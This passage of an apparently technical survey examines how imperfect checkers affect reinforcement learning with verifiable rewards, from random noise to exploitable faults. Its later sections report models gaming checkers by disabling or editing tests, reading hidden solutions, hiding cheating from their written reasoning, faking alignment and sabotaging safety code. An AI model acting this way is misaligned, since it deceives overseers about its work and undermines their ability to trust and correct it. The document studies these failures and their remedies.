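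The expected reward is f for a wrong response and f + J for a correct one. When GRPO subtracts the group's mean, f cancels and only J remains. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. Before the division by the standard deviation, a perfect checker gives the correct responses advantages of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The checker with a J of 0.7 gives 70% as much on average, or +0.525 and −0.175. The division then changes the size of the signal, and how much depends on how often the model is correct.

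### When training improves, stalls or reverses

Rad and colleagues worked out what this weaker signal does over many updates. If p is the share of responses to a prompt that are correct, p changes at a rate proportional to:

(J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so J sets the direction. Accuracy on the prompt rises towards 100% if J is above 0, falls towards zero if J is below 0, and does not change systematically if J is 0. When J is positive, noise changes the speed of learning but not where it ends, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

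This result assumes that the errors are random, the model already gives a correct response occasionally, the updates are small, and there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, the model settles where the pull towards its earlier version balances the reward, so a weaker signal leads to a lower final accuracy. The formula also describes average behaviour and leaves out the random variation in small groups.

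To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. They ran each program against its tests, then flipped some verdicts at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
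|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, because a J only slightly below 0 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to solve the problems. The evidence for "rate, not fate" is weaker, because every noisy run finished below the clean one. The noisy runs might have caught up with more training, but Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data and left the question open.

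### Does noise only slow learning?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that training can tolerate very noisy rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, sampling four responses to each. For a random 40% of the problems, they reversed the reward of every response, so that correct answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. This gives a J of only 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. When they reversed the rewards for half the problems, training failed, as the theory predicts for a J of 0.

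Much of that gain may not have required correct rewards. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "we know that" and "first I need to". The model peaked at 70.2% before it began to reason in circles and run out of space for an answer. If rewarding stock phrases can produce most of the improvement, a good score under 40% noise is weak evidence of how well noisy verdicts teach new mathematics. Tolerance for noise also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4.

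In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP's programming problems. To add noise, they reversed all the test results for a group of responses with a set probability. Late in training, the average validation reward was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within 0.01 of that at noise rates up to 20% and fell by about 0.02 at 30%. Losses grew quickly at higher rates, and the best score of each run averaged 0.900 without noise, 0.817 with 40% noise and 0.599 with 50%.

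Even with 50% noise, the model finished well above its starting score of 0.487. At that rate, the test results carried no information on average, but the penalty for leaving out the code block had no noise, so the model could still learn to finish its response and present the code properly. Some of the improvement at lower noise rates probably came from learning the same thing. The results are also uncertain because there were only 90 validation problems. At 20% noise, the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

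The pattern of the errors mattered as well as their rate. The next table shows the final reward for Qwen3 8B when each test result had a 10% chance of being flipped, so J is 0.8 in every noisy row.

| What one error reverses | Final reward |
|---|---|
| No errors | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 |
| All results for one response | 0.863 |
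| One test's result for one response | 0.852 |

Reversing a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If 10% of groups are reversed, the other 90% outweigh them, and the average advantage keeps its direction and 80% of its size. Errors on individual responses scramble the ranking within the group. Lv and colleagues had expected whole-group reversals to do more harm, so they reversed rewards by question, thinking that errors on individual responses would merely slow training. The MBPP comparison has only two runs for most rows, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

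A real checker would also repeat its mistakes. If it can't parse a particular answer, it will reject that answer on every pass. Plesner and colleagues instead drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a problem with reversed rewards on one pass would usually have correct rewards on the next.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether more computing power could make up for noise. The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, varying the error rate and the number of responses per prompt. Sampling more responses brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap with clean training. This doesn't refute the theory of Rad and colleagues, which concerns very long training. More responses per prompt give a better estimate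 of the average signal but don't raise J. For a developer with a fixed budget, however, noise that only slows learning still produces a worse model.

### Whether false positives or false negatives cost more

The two error rates contribute equally to J, but which one does more harm has varied between experiments. In the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, false positives did more harm when J was 0.3. On GSM8K, accuracy fell faster as false negatives increased than as false positives did.

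Dividing by σ may explain this, because it magnifies the signal when nearly all verdicts agree. If a model is usually wrong, a checker that makes only false negatives rejects nearly all of its responses, while false positives would make the verdicts more mixed. With J at 0.3, p at 13% and groups of eight, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by about 0.75 if all the errors are false negatives, but by only about 0.60 if all are false positives. This gap is the same in both cases when p is 50%, and above that it is smaller with false negatives.

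This fits the low accuracy in the programming experiment. It would also fit the GSM8K result if those models solved more than half of the problems for most of their training, which is plausible for school mathematics but unconfirmed. Rad and colleagues' formulas are also consistent with this for the late stages of training. Without false negatives, the share of wrong responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with them it shrinks only as 1/t. They cite these rates as support for tolerating false negatives, although the share shrinks faster without them.

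Plesner and colleagues also trained with 25 combinations of the two error rates, but their design can't show whether the two kinds of error affect training differently. One random decision determined whether the checker would reject every correct program in a group, and another determined whether it would accept every wrong one. If only one of these happened, all the programs got the same reward and the group gave no signal about correctness, so both kinds of error had the same effect.

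Real false negatives are also spread unevenly. TinyV found that a checker can reject the only correct response to a problem the model has just begun to solve.

### Wrong reference answers that match the model's mistakes

Some checker errors are systematic but give the model no trick that works across problems. If a stored answer is wrong, the model can earn the reward only by giving that wrong answer, which is useless on other problems. The error still does harm, because training rewards the same wrong answer every time the model meets the problem.

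Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong references that came from the model's own mistakes. Earlier work had used supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to mathematics problems as "100% incorrect" training references and found surprisingly little harm. Zhu and Kang removed the 16.4% of these answers that were actually correct and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

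The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition, than it did when trained on correct references. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. When only 10% of the references were wrong, the model still lost an average of 1.5 points across the benchmarks.

The model earned 149% more reward when trained with the wrong references than with the correct ones, because it already tended to make the same mistakes. Its solutions also became less varied. With several attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than before training.

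J helps explain why these errors don't average out. When a problem's reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer, so n is 1 and J equals −f, which is negative whenever the model sometimes gives the wrong reference answer. The average J over the whole dataset can still be positive, so it doesn't reveal the problems on which training moves the model towards an error. The leaky tests in Zhang's experiment had a milder effect, perhaps because they accepted correct programs as well as wrong ones.

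Zhu and Kang tested whether ordinary human mistakes do similar damage. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. They then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected version. This is stronger evidence about real training than the deliberately wrong mathematics references, because the dataset's builders had actually made these errors.

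### Errors that cluster within a group

A group of responses gives some protection against independent checker errors. If two of eight responses are correct and the checker has an independent 10% chance of rejecting each, it rejects both only 1% of the time. But if both answers are intervals and the checker can't parse intervals, it rejects both. If this happens in 10% of groups with two correct responses, the false-negative rate is still 10%, but the checker rejects both correct responses 10% of the time instead of 1%.

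Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this clustering in 24,998 groups of eight responses that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote to mathematics problems. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, where 0 would mean independence and 1 would mean that all eight verdicts were right or wrong together. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent responses:

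8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs. It was much higher for answers with more structure, at 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots.

Xin cautions that differences in difficulty between problems could produce some of this correlation. If a checker makes few errors on easy problems and many on hard ones, errors will cluster by problem even if they are independent within each group. Xin also calculated the correlation from the rule checkers' verdicts and stored answers, not from the study's human labels, which makes it harder to separate checker errors from the model's own failures. Switching between the four rule checkers had little practical effect, since any two of them disagreed about the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Xin did not train a model to see whether the clustering affects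 learning.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a checker's error rates can use a formula to compensate for them. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes two such corrections.

The backward correction needs both rates. It replaces the reward r with:

(r − f) / J

With f at 10% and n at 20%, a pass gives a reward of 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a fail gives −0.1 / 0.7 ≈ −0.14. A correct response then receives 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0. These averages are the same as with a perfect checker, but individual rewards vary more as J shrinks. If both rates are 40%, a pass gives 3 and a fail gives −2, so each checker error causes a larger change in the wrong direction.

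The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, n. It multiplies each response's contribution to the update by a weight, which can be n for a pass and −(1 − n) for a fail. In the same example, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A correct response has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong one has 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J. The update therefore favours correct responses without an estimate of f. Gupta and Joshi explain that a developer can estimate n during training by sending about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small model for review.

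Both methods have to come after GRPO's reward normalisation. The backward formula, for example, subtracts a constant from every reward and divides the result by another constant, so normalising afterwards would undo it.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the developers added false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues' corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule reward. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, a related method, uses a labelled sample to estimate the chances of a wrong reward, then corrects for them. It gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with real reward models.

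The corrections fail here because a single error rate can't identify which stored answers are wrong. The formula would adjust a verdict's weight in the same way whether its reference was right or wrong. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates on a dataset with 50% wrong references, but it brought no consistent improvement over ordinary GRPO. Models trained with the forward correction on the uncorrected database examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the corrected examples.

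### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

A reward that ignores the response has a J of 0, so the theory predicts no learning. Yet Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and that the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam newer than the model.

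Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Clipping therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones, so random rewards may make the model's already likely outputs more likely. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in code, and reinforcing this would raise its score if reasoning in code tends to lead to correct answers.

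Another possible explanation is contamination: the model may have seen the test problems before it was tested. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that has memorised the problems may have memorised their answers too, and almost any training might help it recall them. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

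*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping, arguing that under random rewards it mainly changes the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, and doesn't supply a useful training signal. Gupta and Joshi also describe evidence that the gains depend on the strength of the starting model and can occur outside the Qwen family, so contamination of Qwen models can't be the whole explanation.

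To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the problem, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or preceded by the instruction "Solve the math problem". Accuracy differed sharply between the two versions, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On this account, the instruction prompts the model to do something useful that it already knows how to do, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

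These explanations are compatible, and the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so it is still uncertain how much each explanation matters. All of them make a higher benchmark score weak evidence that a checker works. If a new checker had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 25 points, it would have beaten random rewards by only 3.6. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend training comparison models with random rewards and with rewards for format alone. They also recommend using benchmarks newer than the model, testing for contamination, and repeating the experiment on more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

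## Checker errors the model learns to exploit

A model can learn to exploit a checker's false positives if two conditions hold. It must sometimes produce whatever triggers the error, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model samples. Responses with the trigger must also receive more reward on average than honest attempts.

Suppose a mathematics checker also accepts any response that contains a certain word. At the start of training, 20% of responses are correct and 5% contain the word, independently of whether they are correct. The false-positive rate is then 5% and Youden's J is 0.95. Random errors at that rate would hardly slow training, but here a response with the word always earns a reward of 1, while one without it earns 0.2 on average. Training therefore favors the word, as it favored the answer "{" in Huang and colleagues' experiment. As the word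 becomes more common, the false-positive rate rises until nearly every response passes.

The first condition is often not met. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to train open models against an insecure checker. The models learned to exploit it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

### Faults planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted triggers in a checker. They trained two pretrained models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo 3 7B, with a variant of GRPO on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so they could track true accuracy alongside the faulty checker's reward. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums.

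| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No fault | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

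The false negatives did almost no lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training, since Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

A checker that accepted near misses did more damage than one that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. By about step 50, nearly every response passed the near-miss checker, so the responses within most groups got equal rewards and learning stalled.

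The two keywords had such different effects because the model answered differently with each. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Training reinforced the correct method along with the word until every response passed, and then accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. This habit replaced step-by-step arithmetic.

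### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. For each phrase t they first calculated its conditional advantage:

C(t) = the average true advantage of the responses that contain t

The true advantage is the GRPO advantage that an accurate checker would give. C(t) is positive if responses with the phrase tend to be better than the others in their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

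| Trigger phrase | Responses with it before training | C(t) | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, so the two checkers accepted a similar share of wrong answers at the start, but one run ended at 68% and the other at 2%. "To the result" belongs to a normal description of addition, while "reason step by" comes from the prompt, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rare enough that the model learned to solve the problems rather than exploit the checker.

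A checker with a lower initial error rate can even do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that passed by accepting near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it. Models trained this way ended up less accurate than those trained with the full range, especially OLMo, apparently because the one-sided reward taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

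Other runs tested the two conditions more directly. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it. The pretrained models did not exploit the fault either when the checker accepted "python" only half the time. Writing "python" would then earn about 0.5 on average, which is more than honest attempts earn at the start of training but less than they earn later. Honest attempts may therefore have started earning more than "python" before the models learned to write it often.

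The pattern held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but the evidence comes from one arithmetic task with faults that people designed. Frequency and conditional advantage are also hard to use as warnings, because a developer would need an oracle and prior knowledge of the trigger.

### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found an accidental, exploitable fault in a checker. Each task describes several trains, some going east and some west, and asks for a short logical rule that explains their directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tests whether the rule gives every train the right direction. A response that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no rule.

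The stricter check renames every train and car, then tests the same response again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. A response counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano took the shortcut 368 times, including on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. The full GPT-5 took it only four times. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning effort but took it more than 80 times at its highest. Some responses disguised the list as a rule that named individual cars.

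The models that Helff and colleagues believe were trained without RLVR never took the shortcut. That comparison is only suggestive, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and the first Olmo 3 models took no shortcuts despite having RLVR training. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more RLVR training, took 13 shortcuts.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model twice, once with each check. With the original check, the reward and the stricter score rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

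The stricter check closes this loophole, but renaming leaves each train's colours and lengths unchanged. A response could therefore still pass by describing every eastbound train separately by its cars, without finding the common rule.

Models also learn such shortcuts when the checker is an LLM judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a training run in which 94% of responses became a stock opening phrase that the judge accepted.

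### Cheating inherited from a few examples

A model that would not find an exploit by itself can learn one from its fine-tuning data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a task in which the model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the model's expression solves the original problem. A response counts as cheating if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

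With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then tried fine-tuning the other six before reinforcement learning, using the 15,599 of about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it had occasionally cheated, and the filter kept those solutions because it used the same faulty test. They made up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples.

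During the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat within 100 steps, and their cheating rates peaked at 80% to 90%. Their ability to solve the problem without cheating collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all after the same preparation, so a few bad examples don't have this effect on every model.

Raising the share of cheating examples in a 2,000-example fine-tuning set from 5% to 10% or 20% also made three smaller models start cheating sooner. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set and around 50% with the other two.

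The examples also influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the problem to fit an answer it could compute.

The habit partly carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models HumanEval problems with a few visible tests and used GPT-5 nano to judge whether passing programs were written only to satisfy those tests. The share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for a Qwen model specialised in code. The models copied expected values into their programs instead of editing the test, so they had learned something broader than how to edit tests. GPT-5 nano's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

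### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tests 20 models on 25 scenarios and scores each model by the average share of runs in which it cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives more of the ranking, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

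In these figures, Gray Swan counts agents that fool a checker, cross a boundary, or reach their goal in a way that defeats the purpose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, detect cheating with a program instead of a judge. For each of 89 programming tasks, they put a folder with the solution and the hidden tests in the agent's workspace, and the program records whether the agent opens those files. The models date from mid-2026 or earlier. The table shows the share of runs in which each model opened the files under three of the five prompts they tried.

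| Model | No instruction | General warning not to exploit flaws | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

An agent that opens the files when no instruction forbids it isn't always being dishonest. In one run without an instruction, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The general warning not to cheat is the most informative condition, because a developer can give that warning but can't list exploits that nobody has found yet. The warning roughly halved the rate for four models and failed for Gemini. Roth and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds, because agents may have cheated in ways that don't involve the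 folder.

A model's cheating rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran the four models other than Gemini on two older benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted-folder tasks and least often on ImpossibleBench. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found similar variation across 21 text games, even between planted faults of the same type.

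These benchmarks measure finished models, so they can't establish how much of the cheating came from faulty checkers in training.

### Effects on other behaviour

Learning to exploit a checker may also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In an experiment reported in November 2025, Anthropic researchers fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from their own production systems. Once the model cheated successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its scores rose on all six of their measures of misaligned behaviour. According to a summary by Khalifa and colleagues, the model pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code meant for safety work.

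The model learned about exploits from the synthetic documents and might not have found them alone, so it is hard to judge how often this would happen in ordinary training. Although the documents supplied this first condition for exploitation artificially, the later change in behaviour still needs an explanation.

One explanation is that the model learns a general lesson from being rewarded for something it regards as wrong. The effect of a remedy called inoculation prompting fits this explanation. Developers state in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable, so cheating is no longer disobedience. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, this almost eliminated blatant misalignment in Anthropic's experiment, and Anthropic has confirmed that it uses the technique to train Claude. The paper's other two remedies were preventing the cheating and making safety training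 more diverse.

In August 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which links to early follow-up research. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary, says the research deliberately created a reward-seeking version of Claude. InternetUA reports that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. Anthropic attributes the security incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. That resembles exploiting a checker, but it doesn't establish that faulty rewards caused the incidents.

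In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published a study of reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward, whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. They found that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. The resulting models may act against their developers' intentions when they believe doing so will earn more reward.

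Training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about what the grader will reward, even without a special prompt. OpenAI considers such reasoning a poor measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down. A reward-seeking model could also behave well whenever it expects the checker to be accurate, so good behaviour on a well-checked task would not rule out reward-seeking.

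A December 2026 attempt to find the wider effect in Olmo 3 was unsuccessful, and Qwen and Llama models differed in Countdown-Code. These results suggest that the effect depends on the model and on how it learns to cheat. It is a risk in some training set-ups, but the evidence doesn't show that every exploited checker causes it.

Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. When these agents moved to a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat.

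### What the remedies were tested on

Developers have several defences against exploitation, but few studies have tested them during training. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

The renaming check worked in training, but Helff and colleagues designed it for a shortcut they already knew. Stricter checks protect less well against unknown triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge fine-tuned on responses that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a fresh search still found triggers that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes automatically searching the checker for faults before training. This could catch programming mistakes earlier, but it can't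 reproduce everything a model will do in training.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three frontier models tried to cheat on 1,860 tasks and succeeded on 22%. Repairing an environment can work well once someone has found the fault. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), making the environments harder to exploit cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. They also cite a repair program by Rajan that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60 in total. Both results concern finished models or fixed attacks, and a model in training has far more attempts to find another exploit.

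Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty arithmetic checker with an accurate one at regular intervals. When they used the accurate checker on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse took an accurate checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. Every response then passed the faulty checker, so the model learned only from the steps that used the accurate one. Using an accurate checker half the time may be impractical for a developer who chose a faulty one because accurate checkers were too expensive.

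*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses labels from an audit of some responses to correct the direction of each update. The method reduced cheating and raised accuracy in contextual bandits, where each choice gets an immediate reward. This setting is much simpler than training a large model on long tasks.

**Detecting and penalising cheating.** Khalifa and colleagues compared four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the model most prone to cheating in their study. Each kept cheating below 20%, but they had very different effects on honest performance:

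| Remedy | What it requires | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions not to change the tests | a longer prompt | fell to zero with strict wording, about 40% with milder wording |
| Inoculation prompting | a different prompt in training | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for cheating | a detector during training | recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating examples before fine-tuning | an oracle, used once | about 78%, the best result |

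A model can therefore have a low cheating rate even though it has stopped solving the problem. Removing the bad examples worked best because the model never learned to cheat from them, but it would not stop a model that discovers cheating by itself. The penalty also reduced cheating outside the training task, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval.

The cheating was unusually easy to detect in this case because every cheat required changing a file, and a program could compare the files before and after. Subtler cheating is harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite an LLM detector whose macro F1 on coding cheats rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts, but it still scored between 0 and 0.4 on cheats that depended on the meaning of the code.

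Another approach is to detect activity inside the model that is associated with shortcuts and reduce the advantage of responses that show it. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut cheating from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that could overwrite its own evaluator. The share of programming problems the model solved rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%.

Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid detection. Khalifa and colleagues describe earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which o3-mini at first openly rewrote grading scripts. Under stronger training pressure, it continued to cheat at high rates but kept its intention out of its written reasoning.

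**Learning from demonstrations.** *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines the checker's reward with a second reward for output that resembles human demonstrations. On the Countdown-Code task, this nearly matched training with the true reward and produced very little cheating, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. Other models had cheated heavily after being fine-tuned directly on data with a much smaller share of bad examples. The method relies on most demonstrations being good, and its developers don't expect it to prevent cheating in every setting.

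## Whether checkers can replace human preference labels

A checker costs little to run and needs no annotators. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have also widely assumed that its rewards are difficult to game. They mention an earlier survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, who argued that RLVR all but eliminates reward hacking because a model can't trick a compiler. A developer persuaded by this might stop buying preference labels. The case for doing so has five premises:

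1. The property that the checker tests is much of what people want.
2. The checker measures that property accurately.
3. It remains accurate while a model trains against it.
4. Training doesn't harm the qualities that nobody checks.
5. Human labels are no better for their price.

A developer can drop every preference label only if these premises hold for everything people use a model for, including jokes and condolence letters. A developer could instead drop the labels for some tasks, such as programming, and keep them for conversation. The premises would then have to hold only for programming, but training on programs must also not make the model worse at conversation.

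Other proposals move human judgement to an earlier stage. Instead of comparing responses, people write the rules, tests, reference answers and source lists that the checker uses. As Tamo and colleagues say, EvidenceRL trains without human preference annotations, but it still relies on other material that people produced. Its correctness reward compares the model's diagnoses with the diagnosis codes in hospital records, and each of its legal questions comes with a correct answer and a relevant passage of law.

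### Factuality labels from a checker

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether a checker could supply preference pairs for factuality. They sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions, then used FActScore's procedure to estimate the share of correct claims in each response. In each pair of responses to the same prompt, they labelled the one with the higher share as preferred. This gave up to about 13,000 DPO pairs for each task.

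The table compares versions of Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own conversational version, trained with human preference labels.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Biography claims correct | Medical claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example responses only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 63.6% |
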